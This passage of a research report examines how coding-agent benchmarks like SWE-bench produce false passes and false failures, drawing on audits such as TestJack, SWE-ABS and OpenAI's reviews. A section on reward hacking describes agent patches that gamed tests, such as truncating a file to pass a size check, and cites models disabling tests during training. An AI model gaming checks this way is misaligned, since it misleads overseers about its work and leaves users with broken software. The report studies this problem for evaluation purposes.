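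Jellyfish, commenting on an early version of the study, suggested that engineers may put the time they save into testing, more careful reviews and old problems in the code. It also reported that pull requests written with AI contain 18 percent more code. Jellyfish has a commercial interest in AI tools proving worthwhile, but its suggestion is reasonable. Some of METR's participants likewise said they wrote different amounts of tests and documentation when they had AI.

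Unmeasured quality can also make the true gain smaller than the counts suggest. Revisions rose at the firms Chen and Stratton studied, and earlier research found that open-source projects that adopted the AI editor Cursor had faster work but more complex code. Both findings suggest a smaller gain. Neither of the large studies measured quality well enough to show which effect is bigger.

A firm could also use AI to cut costs by producing the same software with fewer engineers. Chen and Stratton found no significant fall in engineering jobs, but they could rule out only declines of more than 13.8 percent. Their estimates are therefore consistent with a 10 percent decline, which would mean a firm had become much more productive if its output stayed the same.

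Selection is a more serious problem for Demirer and colleagues' study than for Chen and Stratton's, because individual developers can adopt a tool just as they start a new project, when they would write a lot of code anyway. To see how large this effect might be, Demirer and colleagues repeated their analysis for Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging programs. Commits rose by 23 percent in the long run, far less than the 109 percent for agents working alongside developers, so selection is unlikely to explain most of the extra code.

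The change in releases reported by Demirer and colleagues could still be distorted, because to calculate a percentage change they had to leave out everyone who had published no releases in the weeks before adopting the tool, which was most of the sample. This excludes anyone who used an agent to publish their first program. The doubling of new Apple apps suggests there may be many such people, although the low use of those apps suggests their work has added less than the number of releases would imply.

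None of these explanations accounts for the whole gap, and several are probably true. Two studies using different data and methods found that finished work grew much less than code did. Chen and Stratton also observed longer reviews and more revisions, which gives some direct support to the bottleneck explanation, while the idea of unmeasured improvements has no direct support yet.

### Resolved issues and releases as proxies

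Resolved issues and releases are better measures than lines of code, but they can still count software that doesn't meet its requirements. Suppose the shop from the CSV example deploys Program A and closes the issue, although addresses with commas still spill into the wrong column. A week later the bookkeeper complains, someone opens a second issue, and a developer fixes the problem. The team has now resolved two issues. A team that had written Program B would have delivered the same feature with less trouble for the bookkeeper, but would have resolved only one issue.

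Release counts have the same weakness, because a team that ships a faulty version usually has to ship another to repair it. A rise in either count can therefore come from more useful work or from more mistakes. He et al. found that pull requests for bug fixes had grown faster than pull requests overall, but without records from the company's issue tracker, they could not tell whether developers were fixing old faults or new ones.

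Downloads and ratings reflect users' choices and opinions, but they measure popularity. A payroll program with one customer may do everything that customer asked for and never appear in an app store. Demirer and colleagues' data leave out this kind of internal business software. Checking whether the program meets its requirements means comparing what it does with what the customer asked for.

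## How can code pass its tests and still miss its requirements?

In the CSV example, Program A passed all three tests but split addresses across two columns. Researchers have recently looked for false passes like this one in thousands of patches written by real coding agents.

### Tests, requirements and the reference solution

Yao and colleagues describe the problem with three sets of behaviour. B(T) is the behaviour that a benchmark's tests check, B(P) is the behaviour that the task requires, and B(G) is everything that the reference solution does. (P stands for the prompt and G for "ground truth".) In a well-formed task,

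B(T) ⊆ B(P) ⊆ B(G)

where ⊆ means "lies within". The tests check some of what the task requires. The reference solution does everything the task requires, plus some things that its author had to decide one way or another.

In the CSV export, the header row belongs to all three sets. The shop asked for quotation marks around values that contain commas, but no test checks them, so they belong to B(P) but not to B(T). If the reference solution also happens to list the newest orders first, that behaviour belongs only to B(G), because the shop never specified a sort order and no test checks for one.

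Code can pass its tests and still break a requirement that the tests don't check. This is a false pass. A patch can also differ from the reference solution without breaking any requirement. For example, a patch that lists the oldest orders first is acceptable if the requirements don't specify a sort order, even if the reference solution lists them differently.

### How TestJack audits a patch

Yao and colleagues built TestJack, a system of AI agents that looks for unmet requirements in patches that pass their tests. For each patch, it tries to find what they call a witness test, which checks something the task requires and which the reference solution passes but the patch fails.

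TestJack uses the prompt to choose what to test, and the reference solution only to confirm the expected answer. If an AI wrote extra tests from the prompt alone, it might misread the prompt and, for example, expect quotation marks around every value. Correct patches would then fail, with no sign that the test was at fault. If an AI instead rejected every patch that behaved differently from the reference solution, it would wrongly reject the patch that lists the oldest orders first.

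One of the audits covered a SWE-bench Pro task involving Navidrome, a program for streaming a music collection. Agents had to track the image files for each album, and the prompt explicitly required a new database column for their locations. GPT-5.6 submitted a patch that passed the tests.

TestJack's audit agent first sets up three copies of the codebase: one with the patch, one with the reference solution and one with no change. A benchmark test that passes on the unchanged copy can't show that the patch solved anything. The agent then splits the prompt into requirements and notes which the tests cover. For Navidrome, the tests covered one of the six required behaviours, which was that a folder scan had to pick up the file name "cover.jpg".

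Next, the agent checks the patch for new code that the tests never run and for signs that code was written only to pass the tests. It also makes small deliberate errors in the code to see whether any test fails, a technique called mutation testing. In the Navidrome patch, the tests ran only 6.7 percent of the added lines.

For each suspected fault, the agent writes a test. Here, the test set up a temporary database and checked for the new column. The reference solution passed, but GPT-5.6's patch failed because it added the field to the program without creating the column in the database. The program could find an album's images but had nowhere to record them. Navidrome's own older tests also fail on this patch, but the benchmark doesn't run them.

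Finally, a second AI agent reviews each new test against the prompt and rejects any that check for something the prompt does not require. TestJack counts a pass as false only if the patch fails at least one of the remaining tests. This result is more useful than an AI's opinion of the code, because anyone can rerun the failed test and read what it checks.

### How many passes are false?

Yao and colleagues audited 4,487 passing patches by recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models. TestJack rejected 1,545 of them, or 34.4 percent. Counting those patches as failures lowers the success rate across all 8,862 attempts from 50.6 to 33.2 percent.

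| Benchmark | Passing patches | Rejected | Share rejected | Resolution rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SkillsBench (13 tasks) | 55 | 10 | 18.2% | 64.7% → 52.9% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% |
| SWE-Marathon (2 tasks) | 28 | 15 | 53.6% | 35.4% → 16.5% |

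DeepSWE's rate of false passes is almost six times that of SWE-bench Verified. This is surprising because DeepSWE uses 113 new tasks with handwritten tests, specifically to avoid the weak tests that SWE-bench inherits from old pull requests.

This does not show that handwritten tests are worse. All the patches for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro came from GPT-5.6, whereas those for DeepSWE came from several models. DeepSWE's tasks are also meant to be long, and longer tasks have more requirements that an agent can miss. Suppose an agent meets each untested requirement 95 percent of the time. If a task has two untested requirements, about 10 percent of passing patches will be false passes. If another task has ten, about 40 percent will be, even if its tests cover a larger share of its requirements than the first task's tests do.

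DeepSWE also accounts for 63 percent of the passing patches and 80 percent of the rejections. Without it, TestJack's rejection rate is 18.6 percent. The overall rate of one in three therefore reflects this mix of benchmarks, and it would be a mistake to apply it to coding agents in general.

### How reliable is the audit?

GPT-5.5 carried out the audits, and Yao and colleagues did not compare its verdicts with those of human experts in any of their four experiments. Anyone can check that a patch fails a test, but GPT-5.5 had to judge whether the prompt required the tested behaviour. In a DeepSWE task about web cookies, the prompt included an instruction to send "secure" cookies only over HTTPS. TestJack rejected a patch that also sent them over wss, another encrypted protocol. The patch did break the instruction, but many engineers would probably accept it.

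A cheaper version of TestJack gives some idea of how much the verdicts can vary. It writes tests for each task before looking at any patch, fully audits a few patches, and runs all the resulting tests on the others. Of the 42 patches that had passed in the cookie task, the tests written in advance rejected 11. Full audits of three more patches produced four further tests, which rejected another 13.

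Yao and colleagues tried this version on three benchmarks, where it caught 72.4 percent of the patches that the full audit had rejected, at 15.4 percent of the cost. The full audit costs roughly $9 per patch, going by their figures, so the saving matters. But the cheaper version also rejected about 950 patches that the full audit had accepted. These made up about half of its rejections, giving it a precision of 49.2 percent.

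The 49.2 percent measures agreement between two versions of TestJack, so it doesn't show which version was right. If the full audit overlooked faults that the shared tests caught, 34.4 percent is too low. Yao and colleagues instead attribute the disagreement mainly to vague prompts. In one task, a program monitors a website and declares it recovered after two successful checks in a row. The prompt did not say whether the counter in the recovery message should show 2, for the checks just completed, or 0, because the count had reset. The reference solution reported 0 and all seven audited patches reported 2, but it would be unfair to reject the patches for that.

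Yao and colleagues blame the prompt for a missed requirement if the prompt never states it and most models miss it. By this rule, 29 of DeepSWE's 113 prompts are too vague in at least one respect. The rule is sensible, but they acknowledge that it can excuse models when most of them neglect a requirement that is clear without being stated.

The method also assumes that B(P) lies within B(G). If the reference solution misses a requirement, it will fail any test of that requirement, and TestJack will discard the test. For example, if the CSV reference solution also failed to handle commas, TestJack could not reject Program A for splitting addresses. The 34.4 percent does not include false passes of this kind. The other assumption, that B(T) lies within B(P), fails when a test is overspecified, which mainly causes correct patches to fail.

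These errors push the estimate in both directions, and nobody has measured their size, so the overall rate is uncertain. The Navidrome case is much clearer, because the prompt asked for a column and the patch did not create one.

### Plausible and correct patches

Researchers ran into the same problem in automated program repair, well before AI agents could write software. A repair tool makes small edits to a faulty program until it passes a test suite. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) defines a patch as plausible if it gives the right output for every input in the test suite. A correct patch removes the defect, so a plausible but incorrect patch is a false pass.

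The tool GenProg had reportedly fixed 55 of 105 defects, but Qi and colleagues found correct patches for only 2. For 37 of the 55, none of the patches was even plausible, because some of the test scripts checked only that the program finished without an error code and did not check its output.

Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion of functionality. If a feature crashes on one input, deleting the feature stops the crash, and a test suite that barely covers the feature will still pass. Qi and colleagues built a tool, Kali, that only removes functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct patches for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg, a far more complicated tool.

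In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues measured this gap with two independent test suites for short programs that first-year students had written as exercises. GenProg, an automated repair tool, patched the programs using one suite, and the researchers then ran the other. The median patch passed all of the first suite but only 75 percent of the second. Smith and colleagues call this overfitting, a machine learning term for when a model does well on its training data but worse on new data. The students also overfitted when they fixed their own programs.

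In the same experiments, GenProg overfitted less with tests the instructor wrote from the assignment than with tests a program generated from the reference solution. The programs being repaired were only about 20 lines long, so the result is weak evidence about modern software, but it is consistent with TestJack's choice to start from the prompt.

In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) examined whether language models write patches that overfit to tests. Each model wrote a patch and a test from the issue text, and the researchers then ran the benchmark's hidden tests. Among the patches that passed the model's own test, 21.8 percent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 33.0 percent of GPT-4o's failed the hidden tests.

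The models then revised the patches that had failed. With Claude, 22 more patches passed the generated tests, but 14 of those failed the hidden tests, and the overall rate of overfitting rose to 25.5 percent. Both models are now old, so the exact rates matter less than the increase. When a model revises a patch until it passes a test, the pass is weaker evidence that the patch is right.

Stronger tests expose bad patches, but they don't give a repair tool the ability to write good ones. When Qi and colleagues ran GenProg again with stronger tests, it produced no patches. *An Empirical Study on the Suitability of Test-based Patch Acceptance Criteria* checked the output of four repair tools against formal specifications and found that suites of about 100 and 1,000 tests reduced overfitting but led to few new correct repairs. Exposing the bad patches is still enough for someone who only wants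 an accurate score.

*The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair* (2026) argues that overfitting is unavoidable whenever tests stand in for a complete specification. This is right in the sense that no finite set of tests can try every input to most programs. But the size of the problem varies widely. With the same model, TestJack's rejection rate on SWE-bench Pro was nearly four times that on SWE-bench Verified.

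### Two other audits of SWE-bench Verified

TestJack rejected 7.6 percent of the passing patches it audited on SWE-bench Verified. Two earlier studies of the same benchmark reported higher rates, partly because they relied more on the reference solution.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, studied 877 passing patches from three agents. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so they first ran the rest of each project's existing tests. On average, 7.8 percent of the passing patches failed at least one test that the reference solution passed.

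PatchDiff uses a language model to write tests that expose differences in behaviour between a patch and the reference solution. It found differences for 29.6 percent of the passing patches. One example came from SymPy, an algebra program. With automatic evaluation switched off, SymPy wrongly rejected ordinary points as having imaginary coordinates. The reference solution corrected the check. The agent's patch disabled the check in that mode, the same sort of repair GenProg used to make, so SymPy then accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates.

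A patch can differ from the reference solution and still be correct, so Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. The two people inspecting them could not decide about the other 51, even with the code, the issue and a failing test, often because the issue text was too vague to show what the right behaviour was. From these results, Wang and colleagues estimated that 11.0 percent of all passing patches were wrong. If every undecided patch were wrong too, the figure would be about 30 percent.

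In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried to strengthen the benchmark's tests in advance. Their system first writes tests for untested code near the change. It then writes subtly wrong versions of the reference solution and adds tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing patches from 30 leading agents, or 19.8 percent. The top agent fell to fifth place as its score dropped from 78.8 to 62.2 percent.

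In Yu and colleagues' main example, the issue is a request to change how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. The reference solution converts the password to text first. Twenty-five patches do not, and would fail if the password were stored as a number. Yu and colleagues count all 25 as wrong, but their summary of the issue does not mention numeric passwords. The conversion may be an implied requirement or an incidental choice that belongs only to B(G).

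Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks, found 53 tasks whose tests were too closely tied to the reference solution, and corrected those tests by hand. Even without those 53 tasks, the tests rejected 1,683 patches, about 15 percent of the total.

Yao and colleagues later ran SWE-ABS on three other benchmarks, where TestJack's full audit confirmed 50.4 percent of SWE-ABS's rejections. If the same rate held on SWE-bench Verified, the 19.8 percent would fall to about 10 percent, close to the estimates from the other two studies. This calculation is rough because the agents and benchmarks differ. Still, it is reasonable to guess that about one in ten passes on SWE-bench Verified is false, and the evidence for a figure as high as one in five is weaker.

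### Overlooked cases and gamed tests

Some false passes are ordinary mistakes that a human programmer could easily make. One DeepSWE task was to let users of a small programming language assign values to a list in reverse order. Assigning [1, 2, 3] to itself in reverse should give [3, 2, 1]. One patch copied the values one at a time within the same list, so it overwrote the 3 before reading it and produced [1, 2, 1]. The benchmark's tests missed this because they always took the new values from a separate list, where the error can't occur.

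Other patches exploit the test. Another DeepSWE task involved compressed snapshots of running programs, and the test checked only that one compressed file was smaller than another. One patch, with a code comment that began "Just force it to be strictly smaller", passed by cutting bytes off the end of the first file, which made it impossible to decompress.

Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting the reward for a task without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Code can return the expected answers without computing them, behave differently when it detects a test, or interfere with the program that grades it. Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier work in which training by trial and error led advanced models to disable tests instead of improving their code.

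Code alone often can't show whether a false pass came from gaming the test or misunderstanding the requirement. A task from Open Library, an online book catalogue, concerned moving readers' notes from one book record to another. If some notes conflicted with notes already there, the program had to keep both versions and report how many moves had failed. GPT-5.6 wrote code that reported 1 whether there was one conflict or several, and it passed because the test contained exactly one. This looks like gaming, but an honest reader might also have misunderstood the prompt's example, which mentioned "one failure". Yao and colleagues make no claim about the model's intent.

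Most of the false passes examined closely look like incomplete or mistaken work. Yu and colleagues sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error: 47 contained faulty logic, and 35 fixed the main case but missed others. Of the 22 patches that Wang and colleagues judged incorrect, 11 broke something that had worked before and 6 fixed only part of the issue. But these categories describe the fault, not its cause, so they cannot rule out gaming. The patches also came from agents from 2025 or earlier.

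Overlooked cases and gaming both leave the customer with faulty software and inflate scores equally, but the distinction matters for predicting how scores will change. Overlooked cases should become rarer as agents become more careful, while gaming could become more common because more capable agents are better at working out what a test is likely to check.

A program can game tests without intending to deceive. GenProg deleted features, without any understanding of what the tests were for, because deletions were the easiest edits that passed. Yu and colleagues suspect that training modern agents by rewarding them for passing tests has a similar effect. They did not test this explanation, but we would expect it from Goodhart's law.

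Yao and colleagues conclude that evaluators should write new tests after they have seen the patches, because a test written in advance can catch only the mistakes and shortcuts that its author thought of. On the three benchmarks where they compared the systems, SWE-ABS, which writes its tests without seeing the patches, caught 9.9 percent of the patches that TestJack's full audit had rejected. The cheaper version of TestJack caught 72.4 percent. The comparison favours TestJack, since its own audit determined which patches counted as wrong. But when TestJack wrote all its tests in advance, it too caught only 13.4 percent.

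## Why do tests reject code that meets its requirements?

In the CSV example, Program B met all six of the shop's requirements but failed because its error message did not use the exact words "No orders". False failures like this lower an agent's score, and they are harder to prove than false passes. One test of a genuine requirement can show that a passing patch is wrong. But to find out whether a failing patch is wrong or is a good fix that the tests don't accept, someone has to compare it with a request written in informal language.

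### Tests that confirm one fix

Django, the web framework, includes a widget for choosing a date by year, month and day. A user reported that the widget crashed when given a very large number for one of them. The benchmark task built from this report, django-16667, has a test that requires the widget to return exactly "0-0-0" for such input. Aggarwal and Hu point out that the report never specifies what the widget should return. For other invalid dates, the widget already returns whatever the user submitted. A patch that did the same for very large numbers would stop the crash and keep the widget consistent, but it would fail the test.

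The test made sense within Django, where it confirmed the developer's own fix and could catch any later change that broke it. It is unfair when a benchmark uses it to grade agents that never saw the fix. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) points out that issues and pull requests often come out of long discussions. People may agree on a detail there and never add it to the issue.

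In the notation used for TestJack, returning "0-0-0" is part of B(T), the behaviour the tests check, but not B(P), the behaviour the task requires.

Some tests depend on names that an agent could only guess. One SWE-bench task is to add type hints to the program diagrams drawn by Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests import get_annotation, a function that the original developer created and that isn't mentioned in the issue describing the task. An agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails because the import error stops the tests from running. Jimenez and colleagues tried to exclude such tasks from SWE-bench, but this one remained in the benchmark.

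Other tests depend on how a function works internally. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a program whose help text left out an option. A patch added the option to the help text that users see, but it scored zero because the test required the help function to return the text instead of printing it.

A test can also cover work that nobody asked the agent to do. One pull request for the algebra program SymPy fixed three issues. The benchmark task describes only one of them, but its tests check all three.

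Tests can even contradict the issue. In another Pylint task, the issue requires the program to follow a standard that puts its data in a particular folder, but the test checks for a different folder. None of the 30 leading submissions that Aggarwal and Hu studied had solved it.

Writing new tests for a benchmark doesn't fully prevent these problems. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), which examines a set of command-line tasks called Terminal-Bench, observes that designers make assumptions about how an agent will solve a task, which fail when the agent finds a valid solution the designers didn't expect.

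### Rating tests from 1 to 4

Aggarwal and Hu developed a scale for overspecified tests, the Spec-Test Coverage Gap. It is based on whether the tests would pass every correct fix that competent developers might write from the specification, without seeing the tests or the original solution. The examples below apply the scale to the hypothetical CSV export.

| Score | What the tests check | Example |
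|---|---|---|
| 1 | Behaviour that the specification describes | The file begins with a header row |
| 2 | Details that a careful reader would infer | The filter also works when only one order matches |
| 3 | One valid choice among several | The error message is exactly "No orders" |
| 4 | How the developer wrote the fix | A private function has a particular name |

Two AI judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, score each task separately. They read the specification and the tests, but not the codebase or the reference solution. A task counts as overspecified only if both judges give it at least a 3.

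Aggarwal and Hu checked the judges on 206 tasks that they had set aside while writing the instructions. The judges flagged 100 (89 percent) of the 112 tasks that human auditors had identified as overspecified, and 4 (4 percent) of the 94 tasks known to be sound. Requiring both judges to agree greatly reduced the number of sound tasks flagged, because GPT-6.1 Sol alone flagged 17.

These results are good, but the check used clear cases. A task counted as sound only if three human reviewers had found no fault with its tests and at least 90 percent of leading submissions had solved it. In all four flags counted as wrong, the tests did require a choice that the specification left open, such as an exact error message. Agents tended to make the same choice as the original developer, so most submissions still passed. Nobody has measured the judges' accuracy on borderline tasks.

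The judges flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23 percent) and 258 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro (35 percent). Both figures are surprisingly high, given that human reviewers had screened SWE-bench Verified for unfair tests and SWE-bench Pro gives agents an explicit list of requirements. The SWE-bench Pro figure is less certain because Aggarwal and Hu had no tasks from that benchmark that were known to be sound, so they couldn't measure how often the judges flagged sound tasks by mistake.

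On SWE-bench Verified, the top 30 submissions solved an average of 31 percent of the flagged tasks and 88 percent of the others. Flagged tasks tend to be harder, which explains some of this gap. But among tasks that human reviewers expected to take less than 15 minutes, the submissions still solved only 41 percent of the flagged tasks and 93 percent of the rest.

### Loosening the tests

If the flagged tests are too strict, loosening them should let some failed patches pass. Aggarwal and Hu tried this with patches from the top 30 submissions to SWE-bench Verified. They left out any patch that had failed a regression test, because it had probably broken something else. This left 2,186 failed patches on 108 flagged tasks.

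Claude Opus 5.5 then edited the tests to remove only the checks that the specification did not support. In one task, the original test required Django to store the maximum length of a username as the number 255. Some patches stored it as the text "255", which produces the same web page. The edited test accepted both.

The edited tests still had to reject the old code and accept both the reference solution and the patches that had solved the original task. Claude produced valid tests for 93 tasks and declined to change the other 15. With the new tests, 1,331 of the 2,186 patches (61 percent) passed. Patches for the 15 unchanged tasks counted as failures.

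Weakening a test can let more patches through even if the original was fair. Aggarwal and Hu therefore ran a control in which Claude had to loosen one requirement in each of 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. This time, 29 percent of 417 previously failing patches passed, most of them on five tasks. In four of those five, the patches that Aggarwal and Hu inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one, so the original tests had probably rejected them correctly.

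The difference between 61 and 29 percent is good evidence that many flagged tests reject correct code. When Claude was free to leave the tests alone, it changed none of the 79 control tasks. This is weaker evidence, because Claude was also one of the two judges and may have repeated its earlier verdict.

If every patch that passed the loosened tests were correct, each of the top 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, raising its score by at most 12 percentage points. Aggarwal and Hu call these gains upper bounds because a patch may be wrong in the part that the new test no longer checks. For the Pylint folder task, the new test accepts almost any full path that includes the program's name, so it would accept a temporary folder that the issue gives no reason to use. The three conditions do not stop a test from becoming too loose in this way.

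The bound applies only to the flagged tasks, so overspecified tests that the judges missed could add to it.

False passes and false failures can also cancel out in a total score. One of the two leading submissions solved 396 tasks and would gain up to 41 more with the loosened tests. If about one in ten of its passes is false, it would also lose about 40. Its score would barely change, although the benchmark would have given the wrong result on about 80 tasks.

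### Adding the missing requirement

The alternative is to keep the test and tell the agent what the test requires. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* with SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks built much like SWE-bench.

The first step was to look for tests that reject correct code. When an AI judge suspected that a test was too strict about some detail, an agent wrote a fix that followed the issue but handled that detail differently from the reference solution, then ran the tests on it. In 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55 percent), the tests rejected a fix that at least one AI judge considered reasonable.

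Two of the researchers checked 45 of the suspicious test conditions without knowing the judges' verdicts. They agreed that 33 of them required something the task had left open, so the true share is probably somewhat below 55 percent. SWE-Gym had not been through the human screening that produced SWE-bench Verified, so we should expect it to have more faults.

Zhang and colleagues then added the missing requirements to the task descriptions. On 154 repaired tasks, a small model's average number of successes in eight attempts rose by 2.1. On 92 unchanged tasks that they measured again, the average stayed the same. On one task, adding a single sentence raised the model's successes from zero to seven. The tests were essentially the same as before, so weaker tests cannot explain the improvement. The new text could have given away part of the solution, but two AI models had checked for this.

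Overspecified tests also affect what agents learn, since developers often train agents by rewarding patches that pass. One SWE-Gym task requires a warning about an outdated feature in pandas, a data analysis library, but does not specify the wording. All eight patches in one set of attempts added a warning. The two that passed had reproduced the original developer's sentence, and four others failed only because their wording differed. Training on these results rewards an agent for guessing or remembering the developer's wording.

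Models that Zhang and colleagues trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 percentage points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro than models trained on the original tasks. The experiment used only one small model, with three training runs for each set of tasks, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

### OpenAI's two audits

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, and OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were caused by errors in the models' code. It selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one.

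In February, OpenAI reported that at least 59.4 percent of these tasks had tests that rejected correct submissions. In 35.5 percent of the tasks, the tests required particular implementation details. In 18.8 percent, they checked functionality that the issue did not describe, and the remaining 5.1 percent had other problems. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4 percent does not represent the whole benchmark. The 82 tasks with faulty tests are about 16 percent of the benchmark's 500.

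The audit also showed that scores on overspecified tasks can be misleading, because they partly measure whether the answer was in a model's training data. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called edit_only, which the issue did not clearly specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later version of Django.

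When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Less than five months later, in July, it published an audit of that benchmark too. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. In one review, AI agents investigated these tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4 percent of the benchmark). In a separate review, five engineers examined each task and found 249 broken (34.1 percent). OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

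The company grouped the problems into four categories. Overly strict tests require implementation details that the prompt does not specify, and underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the tests enforce. Misleading prompts point the agent towards the wrong behaviour. Low-coverage tests, unlike the other three, let incomplete fixes pass. The 30 percent figure includes them, so the share of tasks that reject correct code is smaller.

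The engineers were more likely than the AI agents to call a task broken and to find several faults in it. The two groups differed most over low-coverage tests, which the engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4 percent of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1 percent. Some of the groups' disagreement may be because the agents could run the code and study the surrounding files, which often clears up apparent ambiguities in the prompt. OpenAI does not show which group was right more often. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so faults there could have gone unnoticed.

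Datacurve, which makes the rival benchmark DeepSWE, had already reported that roughly a third of the SWE-bench Pro attempts it reviewed had received wrong verdicts, according to VentureBeat.

### Repairing SWE-bench Pro

Two groups have since tried to fix SWE-bench Pro. Pujun Zheng and colleagues released SWE-bench Pro Verified in September 2026. Aggarwal and Hu report that it began with 119 tasks that people had publicly identified as faulty. Zheng and colleagues revised 102 of them, 75 because the tests required unspecified details such as exact strings or a particular order. Because they started from reported faults, their work cannot show how many faults remain in tasks that nobody has reported.

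In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 731 tasks. In 141 of them, or 19 percent, the main problem was that the tests required something missing from the instructions. The team repaired 119 of these and removed 22. Overall, they repaired 391 tasks and removed 89, but many of the repairs only corrected the scripts that run the tests.

One repaired task asked agents to list the applications on a Mac, using the folder name if the application's own name was unreadable. The agents reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". After Dan and colleagues added an instruction to remove the ".app" ending, all five systems they tested solved the task, which none had solved before.

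Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the reviews. When an engineer edited instructions, a second engineer, who had not seen the original task or the reference solution, wrote a fix from the new text. The team kept the edit only if that fix passed the hidden tests. This is a strong check that the instructions contain enough information, because the second engineer had to work from the text alone.

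Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4 percent on the 642 remaining tasks, while the best score OpenAI cited in July for the original 731 tasks was 80.3 percent. The repairs do not account for the whole increase, because the task sets differ and the models probably do too. The models may also remember some of the fixes, which were public before their training. Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that the roughly 20 percent of original tasks the best model failed were beyond agents' ability. Some of the patches that passed may still not meet their requirements, since TestJack rejected 29 percent of the passes it audited on the original benchmark.

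Adding a tested detail to the requirements makes the grading fair but does not make the detail matter to users. If the Django task told agents to return "0-0-0", they could pass the test, but the benchmark would then partly measure how well they follow an arbitrary instruction. Loosening the test would better match what the person who reported the crash wanted, as long as the new test still rejected bad fixes.

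### Why the estimates differ

In *PAIChecker*, Wang, Xu and He (2026) manually compared each issue in SWE-bench Verified with its pull request and found a mismatch in 68 of the 500 tasks, or 13.6 percent. Only one of these mismatches came from a test that required exact wording missing from the issue. More often, the pull request covered extra work, was incomplete or faulty, or relied on information that appeared only in later discussion. In another category, the codebase already contained part of the fix, which makes a task easier.

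This is compatible with the 23 percent from Aggarwal and Hu, because the two studies looked for different faults. Wang, Xu and He generally treated an issue as incomplete only if a project maintainer had asked for missing information. A maintainer might understand the Django crash and never ask what the widget should return. The AI judges would still flag the task, because several answers are reasonable.

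Both studies found more faults among the tasks that agents fail. Of the 34 tasks that none of 131 agents had solved, 14 (41 percent) had a mismatch, compared with 5.7 percent of the tasks that more than 100 agents had solved.

A small check by METR fits less well with the other evidence. As part of a study of SWE-bench Verified, project maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. They found a valid patch for only one issue, or 3.7 percent. The 1,331 patches that passed Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests make up about 35 percent of the top 30 submissions' patches that had failed the original tests. At that rate, we would expect valid patches for about nine of METR's 27 issues.

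Chance could explain part of the difference. If METR had chosen the issues at random, one valid case in 27 would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 18 percent. But the patches came from a pilot and a later check, and METR notes that it did not select them randomly.

The maintainers in METR's check also applied a stricter standard than Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests. They judged whether they would merge a patch, so they could reject working code for its style. They approved only 68 percent of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged. A patch that worked but needed tidying would therefore not count as a false failure in METR's check, although it could pass the loosened tests.

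The agents probably matter too. METR's study used agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. Weaker agents make more ordinary mistakes on sound tasks, so faulty tests account for a larger share of failures as agents improve. The choice of projects does not seem to matter. METR used scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, and Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 22 of the 95 tasks from those projects (23 percent), the same share as in the whole benchmark.

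METR's result suggests that most failed patches from older agents were probably wrong, but it is weak evidence about how many tasks have overspecified tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that 5 to 10 percent of SWE-bench Verified tasks are faulty. OpenAI's engineers found problems in 82 tasks, and Aggarwal and Hu found 86 where at least one failed patch passed a loosened test. The two counts come from different methods and may not cover the same tasks, but both suggest that the tests for about one task in six can reject a correct fix. Asking maintainers whether each patch in a random sample of failed patches works, instead of whether they would merge it, would give a better estimate.

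## Would maintainers accept the code that passes?

A project's maintainers decide which changes go into its main codebase, and they read the code as well as run it. They may reject a patch that passes every test if it duplicates an existing function, breaks something the tests don't cover or is too hard to follow. METR has compared test results with human review twice, first with its own staff as reviewers and then with maintainers.

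### A first comparison on 18 tasks

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing tool Hypothesis. The original developers had needed 1.3 hours per task on average. The agent passed the hidden tests in 38 percent of its attempts. METR then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged that the projects could not merge any of them without substantial extra work.

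Only 4 of those 15 patches had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, and one got the core functionality wrong. METR guessed that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each one mergeable, about a third of the time the original developer had spent on the whole task.

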